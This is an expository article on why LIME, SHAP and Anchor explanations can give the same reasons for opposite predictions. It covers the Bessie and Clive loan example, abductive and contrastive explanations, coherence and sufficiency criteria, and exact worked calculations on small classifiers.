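# Unsound explanations from LIME, Anchor and SHAP: the same reasons for opposite predictions, and the counterfactual critique

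## How LIME, Anchor and SHAP explain a prediction, and what can go wrong

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) and Anchor (2018) are methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. In their general form, all three treat the model as a black box. They feed it altered versions of an input, record the outputs, and infer which parts of the input mattered. The result is either a few features with weights or a rule with a few conditions, and a person can read it without knowing how the model works internally. Critics from logic and the semantics of counterfactuals object that the named features may also be present in an input that the model classifies the opposite way. If so, it is hard to see how they explain the prediction.

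Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) illustrate the objection with an invented story in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*. Two friends, Bessie and Clive, apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves Bessie and declines Clive. Clive tells Bessie that the bank's AI gave his age range of 30–45 and income range of 50K–70K as the reason. Bessie is baffled, because she got exactly the same reason for her approval. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev hold that similar situations do occur, with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

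A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of several classes, here "approved" and "declined". The class it assigns is its prediction. A feature is one recorded property of the input, such as age. The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of feature values, including those no real applicant has. Two predictions are incompatible if the classifier cannot give both for one input. An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's prediction for that input. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) calls this input the focal point.

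The story doesn't specify how the bank decides, so suppose its classifier approves exactly those applicants who earn at least 50K and have no debts in arrears, regardless of age. Suppose also that half of all applicants earn at least 50K, 96% have no debts in arrears, and the two conditions are independent. Bessie has no debts in arrears, and Clive has one.

### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

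Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near a single input. LIME first represents the input as a string of 1s and 0s that a person can interpret. Each 1 means that a particular word is present in a text, or that a particular patch of similar pixels is visible in an image. LIME then creates altered samples by changing a random selection of the 1s to 0s, converts each sample back into a form the model can process, and records the output f(z), the model's probability for the class being explained.

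Samples close to the focal point x count for more. The weight of a sample z comes from a proximity kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Through the weighted samples LIME fits a linear model g, which simply adds up one coefficient for every one in the string. The explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

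The sum runs over the samples, and z′ is the string of ones and zeros behind the sample z. L measures how much the linear model's output differs from the real model's near x. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it so that at most K features can have a nonzero coefficient. Finding the best K features exactly is computationally intractable, so LIME selects K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows the doctor "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

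LIME's public implementation has a separate procedure for tabular data such as loan applications. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what it computes. By default, it divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so an explanation can name a range such as "income between 50K and 70K". It then draws 5,000 samples. For each sample, it picks a random bin for every feature and a value inside that bin, and marks the feature with a one if the focal point is in the same bin. The features are therefore independent in the samples, even if they correlate strongly in the data.

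The kernel in this version depends only on how many features fall outside the focal point's bins. At the default width, a sample with m of its d features in different bins gets the weight exp(−m / (1.5d)). A sample that shares all the focal point's bins has a weight of 1, and one that shares none still has a weight of exp(−2/3), about 0.51. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the samples as closer to a global than to a local neighbourhood, with the proximity weights as the counterbalance. With weights this similar, the counterbalance is slight, and tabular LIME's approximation is only loosely local.

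### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, had already applied it to models. The features are the players and the model's output is the earnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then had to define what a partial team of features earns, since most models cannot run with inputs missing. Their answer is an expected value:

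v(S) = E[f(z) | the features in S have the focal point's values]

With no feature fixed, v is the model's average output. With all of them fixed, it is f(x), the output for the focal point. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all orderings of the M features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the score is an average: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when feature i comes up, and average over every possible order. Along any one order the moves lead from the average output to f(x), and the scores must therefore add up the same way:

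φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − E[f(z)]

If "approved" counts as 1 and "declined" as 0, the average output is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. For Bessie, revealing her income first raises the expected output from 0.48 to 0.96, and revealing her clean record then raises it to 1. Revealing the record first raises it only to 0.50, and revealing her income then raises it to 1. Income therefore scores the average of its two increases, 0.48 and 0.50, which is 0.49. The clean record scores 0.03 by the same method. The two scores add up to 0.52, the difference between the average output and Bessie's output of 1. For Clive, the same calculation gives +0.24 for income and −0.72 for arrears.

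The sum has a term for every subset of the other features, so nobody computes it directly for a large model. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation, gets the scores from a weighted linear regression of the same form as LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that this works if the regression has no complexity penalty and its kernel gives more weight to samples in which nearly everything or nearly nothing is switched off. In practice they also simplify v(S) by letting the features outside S vary as if they were independent of those inside it. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP, unlike tabular LIME, does no binning. Its scores therefore apply to exact feature values rather than ranges.

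SHAP scores every feature, and readers look at the highest-scoring ones. The top-k features are the k with the highest scores in a LIME or SHAP output, and together with their values they form the stated reason for the prediction. Bessie's top-1 reason is her income.

### Anchor: a rule with a precision threshold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced LIME's weighted list with an IF-THEN rule. For a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad, one of their rules runs: if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit score) is 649 or lower, predict a bad loan. The conditions must be true of the focal point, and the rule must have high precision, which the paper defines as

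prec(A) = E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ], with z drawn from D(z | A)

D is the perturbation distribution, from which the explainer draws altered inputs to query the model, and D(z | A) is that distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule A. Precision is the probability that an altered input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as the focal point. For tables, Anchor keeps the values named in the rule and samples the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset. This preserves the correlations among features outside the rule, which tabular LIME does not do. A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Anchor searches for the qualifying rule with the highest coverage, which is the probability that a sample from D satisfies the rule.

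Anchor cannot compute a rule's precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so it estimates precision from samples and requires it to be at least τ with probability 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it tries to find the most precise of many candidates with as few queries to the model as possible, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm (KL-LUCB) keeps a confidence interval for each candidate. It continues sampling the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the other candidate whose interval reaches highest, until the two intervals separate within a tolerance of 0.1. A beam search carries the ten best candidates forward to the next step, so one bad early choice does not ruin the result. According to *MAnchors* (2025), coverage shrinks and precision grows as the rule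 gains conditions.

An earlier version of Anchor, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest rule that is precise enough, and according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) the default implementation for text still does. Rules can grow long. In an example from the 2018 paper, the model predicts that a man earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, with a probability of only 0.57. His rule has nine conditions because almost any change to his record flips the prediction.

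Bessie's case is easier because one condition is enough to meet the threshold. The rule "If income is between 50K and 70K, predict approved" has a precision of 0.96 in the imagined bank, since 96% of applicants have no arrears. The rule doesn't include arrears, and Clive also satisfies it.

### What the original papers promise

Ribeiro and colleagues present LIME as a local approximation and state that faithfulness near the focal point does not imply faithfulness elsewhere. They add that a model may be so nonlinear, even near the focal point, that no linear explanation is faithful.

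Lundberg and Lee's SHAP divides a model's output among the input's features, and they prove that it is the only method of its kind with three properties. The scores add up to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets a score of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall (consistency). The name "consistency" can mislead, because the property compares two models on the same input, and the theorem does not cover how explanations of different inputs compare.

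Of the three methods, Anchor is described in the strongest terms. The 2018 paper describes an anchor as a sufficient condition for the prediction, meaning that changes to the rest of the input do not matter. The paper's formula is weaker, because it allows up to 5% of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule to get another prediction and does not cover inputs that D never generates.

None of the three methods guarantees explanations that are valid over the whole feature space. Asher and colleagues call an explanation global if it holds for any input with the named features and local if it depends on the focal point. LIME is local by design, and SHAP scores apply to a single input. Anchor falls between local and global because it states a general rule but bases it on a sample.

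Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, noticed that readers generalise from its explanations anyway. Their 2018 paper shows LIME explanations of a neural network's sentiment predictions for two sentences. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the positive sentence, which contains "not bad". A reader who assumed that "not" had the same effect in the negative sentence, which contains "not good", would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues blame unclear coverage, since a LIME explanation doesn't show where it applies, and they propose Anchor as the remedy.

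The Anchor paper also concedes that two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same input. It calls this unlikely because each rule is precise by construction and the method for choosing a set of rules to display favours rules with little overlap. If it does happen, the paper advises alerting the user, investigating, and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Choosing rules with little overlap doesn't help an applicant who receives only one rule. The argument about precision holds on average, but an average doesn't show which applicants a rule gets wrong. Bessie's rule is right for 96% of the applicants it covers but wrong for every declined applicant it covers, and declined applicants are the most likely to ask for a reason. Two of the paper's example rules also overlap slightly. One predicts a bad loan for scores of 649 or lower, and the other predicts a good loan for scores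 from 649 to 699 and amounts from 5,400 to 10,000 dollars. As printed, an applicant with a score of exactly 649 who wants 6,000 dollars satisfies both, though this may just be rounding in the table.

### A counterexample is not a repeated explanation

The name "Bessie and Clive" tends to cover two different complaints. The first is that an explanation has a counterexample, meaning another input that has all the feature values in the explanation but receives the opposite prediction. An explanation is sound if it has no counterexample anywhere in the feature space. The second complaint is that the explainer returns the same explanation for two inputs with opposite predictions. A separate problem is that one prediction can get several different explanations. For instance, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that LIME's random sampling makes its output uncertain.

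When two inputs with opposite predictions get the same explanation, each is a counterexample to the other's explanation, because the features it names are true of both. But an explanation can have a counterexample without being repeated. Bessie's top-1 reason under SHAP is her income, and Clive is a counterexample because he has the same income and was declined. SHAP gives Clive a different explanation, since his arrears rank first in his list at −0.72.

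Marques-Silva and Ignatiev don't keep the two complaints separate. In their dialogue, the bank's AI repeats itself word for word. They attach a weaker general claim to the dialogue, that an explainer may compute an explanation consistent with two inputs that have different predictions. A counterexample is enough to show this.

How easily each method can give the same reasons for opposite predictions follows from its definition, and tabular LIME can do so easily. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, its coefficients depend on the point being explained only through the bins it falls into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same coefficients for a given class, sampling noise aside, even if the model's decision boundary runs between them. Suppose the bank changes its policy and approves everyone who earns 60K or more. Bessie earns 65K and Clive 55K, so both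 fall into the third of four bins, which runs from 50K to 70K. If half the samples in that bin lie above 60K, the model approves half of the samples inside the bin and a third of those outside it (none in the two lower bins, all in the top one). The coefficient of "income between 50K and 70K" for approval is the difference, 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for both Bessie and Clive. If LIME explains "declined" for Clive instead, the coefficient becomes −1/6. Only the sign changes, so a reader who takes the named features as the reason still sees the same reason for opposite decisions.

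Two inputs with different outputs can't have the same complete list of SHAP scores, because the scores add up to the output minus the average output. A list of only the top-k features, however, can be the same for opposite predictions. For example, a classifier might output 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present and 0 otherwise, with the first feature present in 80% of inputs and the second in 40%. For an input with neither feature, the output is 0, and the absence of the first feature contributes 0.48 towards that result, while the absence of the second contributes 0.08. For an input with only the second feature, the output is 1, and the absence of the first feature contributes 0.32, while the presence of the second contributes 0.12. Both inputs therefore get the same top-1 reason, "the first feature is absent", for opposite predictions.

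Anchor is the exception, because under one perturbation distribution a rule's precisions for "approved" and "declined" cannot add up to more than 1. A rule that reaches 0.95 for one of them has a precision of at most 0.05 for the other. On tables, the distribution does not depend on the focal point, so two correctly estimated anchors can never be the same rule with opposite predictions. Anchor could not have produced the conversation between Bessie and Clive at its usual threshold. It can produce the situation in the imagined bank, where Bessie's rule covers Clive and Clive's own rule has to include his arrears.

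## Conditions that exclude the same explanation for opposite predictions

Anchor's precision threshold allows exceptions such as Clive. Logicians have proposed a stricter test that allows no exceptions. Other researchers have proposed conditions that compare an explainer's explanations for different inputs. Some of these conditions exclude every counterexample, while others only prevent the explainer from giving the same explanation for opposite predictions.

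### Sound and abductive explanations

Let f be a classifier, x the focal point and S a set of features. The values that x has on S are a sound explanation of the prediction f(x) if

for every input z in the feature space: if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

This definition does not use probabilities or a perturbation distribution. Bessie's income alone does not meet it, because Clive is a counterexample. Her income and clean record together do meet it, and they still do when her age is added, although the bank ignores age. The complete list of an input's values is always sound, because no other input shares all of them.

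Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also require minimality, to exclude such padding. An abductive explanation is a sound explanation that stops being sound if it loses any one of its features. Other papers call it a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. Bessie's abductive explanation is her income and her clean record, and Clive's is his arrears. One prediction can have several abductive explanations of different lengths, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest.

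Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through a very small case, a classifier with two binary features that outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ or x₂

Consider a neural network that computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) and outputs 1 if the result is positive. For the input (1, 0), the result is 0.5, so the prediction is 1. Varying one feature at a time gives the abductive explanation. If x₁ changes to 0 while x₂ stays at 0, the result falls to 0 and the prediction flips, so x₁ = 1 must stay in the explanation. If x₂ changes to 1 while x₁ stays at 1, the result rises to 1.5 and the prediction remains 1, so x₂ can be left out and the abductive explanation is x₁ = 1 alone.

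### Contrastive explanations and the duality

An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this prediction?" A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not another one?" It is a minimal set T of features for which

there is an input z in the feature space with zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside T, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

Changing only the features in T can change the prediction. For the input (1, 0) of the OR classifier, the only contrastive explanation is {x₁}.

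Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, give a richer example. Alice is employed and rents an apartment in the city centre. The classifier rejects her because it accepts only loan applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. Her abductive explanation is that she is not male and owns no property, because with those two facts fixed, she would be rejected whatever her job or address. Liu and Lorini give her gender as a contrastive explanation, since changing it alone would get her the loan. By the same test, her lack of property is another.

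The abductive explanations of a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets shares at least one member with each of them. Alice's contrastive explanations are {gender} and {ownership}. The only minimal set that hits both is {gender, ownership}, which is her abductive explanation.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report this theorem without a proof and trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. The proof is short:

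- If S is not sound, it has a counterexample z. All the features on which z differs from x lie outside S. Changing them changes the prediction, so they include a contrastive explanation that S misses.
- If S misses a contrastive explanation T, changing only the features in T can flip the prediction while everything in S stays the same. The result is a counterexample to S.
- S is therefore sound exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that do so.
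- Likewise, T can change the prediction exactly when the features outside T are not sound, which means that they contain no abductive explanation. That is the case exactly when T hits every abductive explanation.

The OR classifier shows both directions. At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are each an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation is to change both features. At (0, 0), the only abductive explanation contains both features, and changing either one is a contrastive explanation.

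The duality implies that an explanation with a counterexample omits every feature in at least one contrastive explanation, so it leaves out a set of features that could be changed to reverse the decision. The explanation that cites Bessie's income omits her clean record, and a debt in arrears would be enough to turn her approval into a refusal like Clive's.

### Coherence

Suppose a friend says one day that she isn't hiking because she isn't on vacation, and another day that she is hiking because she has no meeting. On a day when she has neither a vacation nor a meeting, these reasons would support opposite conclusions, so at least one must be wrong. Amgoud (2022) uses this example to introduce coherence, a condition on an explainer as a whole. An explainer is coherent if any two explanations it gives for incompatible predictions assign different values to at least one feature, so that no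 input can satisfy both.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) defines coherence for explanations of classes, such as a bank's general reasons for approving applicants. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) defines it for explanations of single inputs, the form that applies to LIME, SHAP and Anchor.

Sound explanations are always coherent. Suppose E is a sound explanation of "approved" and E′ a sound explanation of "declined". If some input satisfied both, the classifier would have to approve it because of E and decline it because of E′. A classifier gives each input only one class, so no such input exists. Two applicants with opposite decisions can use this to check the explanations in their letters from the bank without access to the model. If no feature has different values in the two letters, at least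 one explanation is unsound.

The converse holds if every input in the feature space gets at least one explanation and each explanation consists of values that the input really has. Suppose a coherent explainer gives Bessie an explanation E with a counterexample, Clive. Clive satisfies E because he is a counterexample to it. He also gets an explanation of his own, E′, and satisfies that too. But E and E′ explain incompatible predictions, so coherence doesn't allow one input to satisfy both, and E therefore cannot have a counterexample.

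Both assumptions are necessary. If the explainer never explained Clive's refusal, nothing could clash with Bessie's explanation. If it gave Clive the false reason that his income was below 50K, the two explanations would differ on income and so would be coherent. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove a matching result for classes. If, in addition, no reason contains a superfluous feature, every reason the explainer gives is minimal and sufficient.

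However, coherence is not a reasonable requirement for every kind of reason. Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe a college that admits only applicants who pass an entrance exam but rejects some who pass, such as first-time applicants with no work experience and poor grades. Passing the exam is a necessary reason for admission, but some rejected applicants also passed. Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat explainers that return necessary reasons as a separate family and prove that the three such explainers they study violate coherence.

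A counterexample therefore refutes an explanation only if the explanation is supposed to be sufficient for the prediction, as an anchor is. A defender of LIME or SHAP could reply that a high-scoring feature is only one contribution among several. On that view, a high-scoring feature needn't be sufficient for the prediction, and it needn't be necessary either. At (1, 1), the two features of the OR classifier get equal SHAP scores if they are independent and equally likely to be 1, yet the prediction would stay the same if either one changed to 0.

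### Consistency and sufficiency as probabilities

Soundness and coherence are all-or-nothing conditions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, replace them with two probabilities. They write e(x) for the explanation of input x and draw a second input z from μ, the distribution of inputs that arise in practice:

consistency at x = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that e(z) = e(x) ]

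sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of z ]

In their example, a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency depends only on the photographs that receive this explanation, whereas sufficiency depends on all photographs containing a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For Anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision if the probabilities come from μ.

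Consistency can be higher or lower than sufficiency. Suppose 100 equally likely applicants earn between 50K and 70K, and the bank approves 96 of them and declines four because of arrears. If the explainer gives the income rule to the 96 and an arrears rule to the other four, the income rule has a consistency of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.96. If it gives the income rule only to Bessie and Clive and gives the other 98 different rules, Bessie's sufficiency is still 0.96 but her consistency is only 0.5.

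Perfect consistency means that inputs with the same explanation have the same prediction. Bessie and Clive could then never receive identical letters, but the explanation in Bessie's letter could still apply to Clive, who got the opposite decision. An explainer can also be perfectly consistent while giving explanations that have nothing to do with the model. For example, it could report the age range of each approved applicant and the income range of each declined one. Approved and declined applicants would then never get the same explanation, even though the imagined bank does not use age in its decisions.

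Consistency measures how well a reader can guess the prediction from the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the average consistency equals the accuracy of a reader who sees only the explanation and guesses a class at random. The reader guesses each class in proportion to how often it occurs among inputs with that explanation. If the explanation is just a code for the prediction, this reader is right every time.

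Perfect sufficiency is stronger than perfect consistency. If explanations are always true of their own inputs, the inputs that receive an explanation are among those that satisfy it, so a sufficiency of 1 for every input implies a consistency of 1. Whether it also implies soundness depends on which inputs have a positive probability under μ. If the feature space is finite and every input has a positive probability, a sufficiency of 1 means there are no counterexamples. Counterexamples with a probability of zero don't lower sufficiency, so an explanation can have a sufficiency of 1 and still be unsound when such inputs exist.

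Dasgupta and colleagues consider this dependence on the distribution appropriate. They suggest that an animal recognition system's explanations might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object to relying on a distribution at all, because training data may misrepresent the inputs a model will receive, and those inputs may change over time. Both points are fair, because a rare counterexample matters little to somebody who wants to know how a model usually behaves but does matter to an applicant whose own case is the counterexample.

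Dasgupta and colleagues examine only consistency for LIME and SHAP, because it is unclear when a list of scores for one input applies to another. They find that LIME is not perfectly consistent and that SHAP is, as long as the explanation is the complete list of scores. Reading the top-k features and their values as a rule settles which inputs the explanation applies to, but neither method defines its explanations this way.

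### Separability

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, proposes three conditions for methods that give each feature a weight. Identical inputs must have identical explanations, similar inputs must have similar explanations, and different inputs must not have identical explanations. He calls the last condition separability and writes it with a distance function d:

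if d(xₐ, x_b) ≠ 0, then d(εₐ, ε_b) > 0

Here xₐ and x_b are two inputs, and εₐ and ε_b are the lists of weights that explain their predictions. Separability applies even if the predictions are the same. If a model values two different houses at $400,000 each, Honegger expects at least one weight to differ between their explanations.

Separability would rule out the conversation between Bessie and Clive, because two inputs with opposite predictions are always different inputs. But it would also rule out good explanations. Honegger accepts, for example, that two credit card transactions a model classifies as fraud should get the same explanation if they differ only in the weather, which the model doesn't use. To keep the condition, he assumes that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs, which would exclude a useless weather feature.

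That assumption doesn't help if explanations are sets of feature values. Neither feature of the OR classifier is useless. The only abductive explanation of (1, 0) is x₁ = 1, and the only one of (0, 1) is x₂ = 1. The input (1, 1) has both of these abductive explanations and no others, so any explainer that gives each input an abductive explanation must give (1, 1) the same one as (1, 0) or (0, 1). This violates separability, although the shared explanation is sound and the predictions agree.

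Explanations with weights can differ in more ways. With independent features that are each 1 half of the time, SHAP gives (1, 0) the scores 0.375 and −0.125, and (1, 1) the scores 0.125 and 0.125. These scores satisfy separability for this pair, but separability still doesn't exclude counterexamples. If Bessie's letter cites her income and Clive's cites his age, the explanations differ, but both may be true of both applicants.

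### Explainers that see only a sample

All of these definitions are easiest to apply if the explainer can examine the whole feature space. LIME and Anchor query the model on a sample, which may omit counterexamples. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the sample contains only (0, 0), with prediction 0, and (0, 1), with prediction 1, the explainer can explain the first prediction by "feature 2 is 0". That explanation fails if the sample also contains (1, 0), with prediction 1, because feature 2 is also 0 there. Over the whole feature space, an explanation is sound only if it includes the values of both features.

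Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that this problem affects coherence too, by showing that a family of explainers violates it. These explainers return every minimal set of feature values with no counterexample in a sample, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe them as an abstraction of Anchor and LIME. The result shows that an explainer could give clashing explanations even if none of them had a counterexample in its sample. The theorem applies to the abstraction rather than the real methods, since Anchor tolerates some counterexamples in its sample and LIME fits a linear model.

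Amgoud and colleagues then ask which conditions an explainer can satisfy together if it sees only a sample. They prove that no such explainer can always satisfy these four:

- Every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Each explanation consists of the input's own values.
- The explainer is coherent.
- No explanation contains a superfluous feature, meaning one that it could lose without admitting a sampled input with a different prediction.

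Their proof needs only three inputs with two binary features: (0, 1) belongs to class 0, (1, 0) to class 1 and (0, 0) to class 2. The argument about Bessie and Clive, restricted to the sample, rules out any explanation that has a counterexample among these three. "Feature 2 is 1" is enough to separate (0, 1) from the other two, so any further feature would be superfluous and this is its only permissible explanation. Likewise, the only permissible explanation of (1, 0) is "feature 1 is 1". But (1, 1), which is not in the sample, satisfies both explanations, and this violates coherence because they are for different classes.

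The same three inputs show that a coherent explainer can't return every explanation that the sample supports. Amgoud and colleagues compare ten conditions. They identify all five minimal impossible combinations and all five maximal possible ones among those that require explanations to use the input's own values and to have no counterexample in the sample.

So a designer has to give something up. Some earlier explainers leave certain inputs unexplained, and others produce incoherent explanations. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to allow superfluous features. They argue that people have a legal right to an explanation, so no one should be left without one, and that incoherence is unacceptable because explanations need to be correct.

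Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals to show how ruling out incoherent explanations can lengthen those that remain. Each animal is described by 16 features and belongs to one of seven classes. The shortest explanations that fit the data are "gives milk" for classifying an antelope as a mammal and "has feathers" for classifying a crow as a bird. No animal in the dataset has both properties, but the feature space contains such an animal, so the explanations are incoherent. One remedy is to keep only explanations that don't conflict with any other explanation the sample supports. The antelope's explanation then includes 14 of the 16 features, and removing any one of them would create a conflict again. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation this long is not very informative.

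Their other remedy is a surrogate, a simple model that agrees with the classifier on every animal in the dataset. They fit a decision tree and compute explanations that are sound for it. The tree classifies the antelope as a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow as a bird because it gives no milk and has feathers. These explanations are short and coherent, but the classifier may disagree with the tree about animals outside the dataset, so it might not classify every animal that gives milk as a mammal. When explanations cover only a sample, coherence no longer guarantees soundness, because inputs outside the sample have no explanations that could conflict with the others.

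It is also debatable whether an animal with milk and feathers should count. Liu and Lorini allow a model's feature space to omit impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. If no animal could have both milk and feathers, the two short explanations would never apply to the same animal, so they would not clash. Amgoud and colleagues suggest resolving clashes with such constraints. The constraints would have to be correct, however, since an input wrongly declared impossible could still turn up as a counterexample.

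More recent axiomatic work has turned from sufficient reasons to "why not" questions. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study explainers that show how a decision could have been different. They determine which sets of conditions these explainers can satisfy together and derive five types of counterfactual explanation. Some explain a single prediction, and others describe the classifier's overall behaviour.

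## Exact calculations on small classifiers

If a classifier has only a few features, one can list every possible input and calculate every score and precision exactly, so sampling noise can't be why two explanations conflict. Such calculations show what LIME, SHAP and Anchor can return, but not how often they do so on real models. Examples below without a named source are illustrations, not published cases.

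### The same scores for opposite predictions

Take again the classifier that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent features is 1, but with different probabilities: x₁ is now 1 in a quarter of all inputs and x₂ in half of them. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 0. Let v(S) be the probability of that prediction once the features in S have their values from (1, 1):

v(∅) = 1/2, v({1}) = 1/2, v({2}) = 1/4, v({1, 2}) = 1

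Revealing x₁ first changes nothing, and revealing it after x₂ adds 3/4, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.375. Revealing x₂ first subtracts 1/4, and revealing it after x₁ adds 1/2, so its score is 0.125.

For the input (1, 0), the prediction is 1. If v(S) is the probability of the prediction 1, all four values are the same as before, so the scores are again 0.375 and 0.125. The top-1 reason is "x₁ = 1" for both predictions. With the earlier probabilities, the predictions shared a top-1 reason but had different scores. Here the scores are also the same, and the explanations differ only in the value shown beside x₂.

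This is consistent with the rule that different outputs need different complete lists of SHAP scores, because that rule compares explanations for the same class, measured from the same average. If SHAP scores both inputs for the prediction 1, then (1, 1) gets −0.375 and −0.125, and its signs differ from the other input's. A clash under SHAP therefore requires a shortened list or a change in the class being explained. A bank makes such a change simply by explaining approvals as approvals and refusals as refusals.

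The rule also gives little protection when a cut-off turns the model's probability into a decision. Two applicants with approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get opposite decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, but the sums of their SHAP scores for approval differ by only 0.02.

The coincidence in the example comes from a symmetry. Because x₂ is 1 exactly half of the time, swapping its two values leaves the input distribution unchanged. The swap also flips every prediction. An explainer that uses only the input distribution and the model's output for the explained class can therefore distinguish the two cases only by the value of x₂.

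The same symmetry applies to LIME. If each feature value is its own bin, then for both inputs the output for the explained class is 1 when the sample matches the focal point on both features or on neither. In the limit of many samples, the two regressions have the same data, so all their coefficients are equal.

The coefficients themselves are easy to find. With the default kernel, the weights have the same effect as if x₁ matched the focal point in 31.8% of samples and x₂ in 58.3%. The coefficient of each feature is the difference in average output between samples that match on it and samples that don't:

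- for "x₁ = 1", 0.583 − 0.417 ≈ 0.165
- for the value of x₂, 0.318 − 0.682 ≈ −0.365

In both explanations, "x₁ = 1" is the only evidence for the prediction. LIME and SHAP also disagree about x₂, which counts against the prediction in LIME and for it in SHAP. LIME's coefficient describes the effect of x₂ while x₁ varies, and x₁ is usually 0. SHAP also includes the case in which x₁ is already known, and in that case x₂ determines the prediction.

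Anchor avoids the clash here. The rule "x₁ = 1" has a precision of only 1/2 for either prediction, so Anchor has to add x₂ to reach its threshold. The two rules it returns then differ in the value of x₂.

### A precise rule with a counterexample

On tables, Anchor can't return one rule for two incompatible predictions at any threshold above one half, but its rule can still have a counterexample, as Bessie's did. Take six independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the classifier

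f(x) = 1 if x₁ = 1 and at least one of x₂, …, x₆ is 0; otherwise f(x) = 0

The classifier predicts 1 for the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Of the 32 inputs with x₁ = 1, only (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gets the prediction 0. The rule "x₁ = 1" therefore has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.969, which passes the usual threshold of 0.95. But the rule also holds for the all-ones input, which gets the opposite prediction.

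Adding "x₂ = 0" would make the rule sound but reduce its coverage from half of all inputs to a quarter. Anchor maximises coverage, so it chooses the unsound rule over the sound one. For the all-ones input, "x₂ to x₆ are all 1" is the only rule built from the input's own values that reaches the threshold with no unnecessary conditions. The unsound rule is also true of that input, but it supports the opposite prediction.

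Raising the threshold does not remove the problem. If n features replace x₂ to x₆, the rule "x₁ = 1" has a precision of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so seven such features are enough to pass a threshold of 0.99. For every threshold below 1, there is a classifier of this kind whose anchor has a counterexample.

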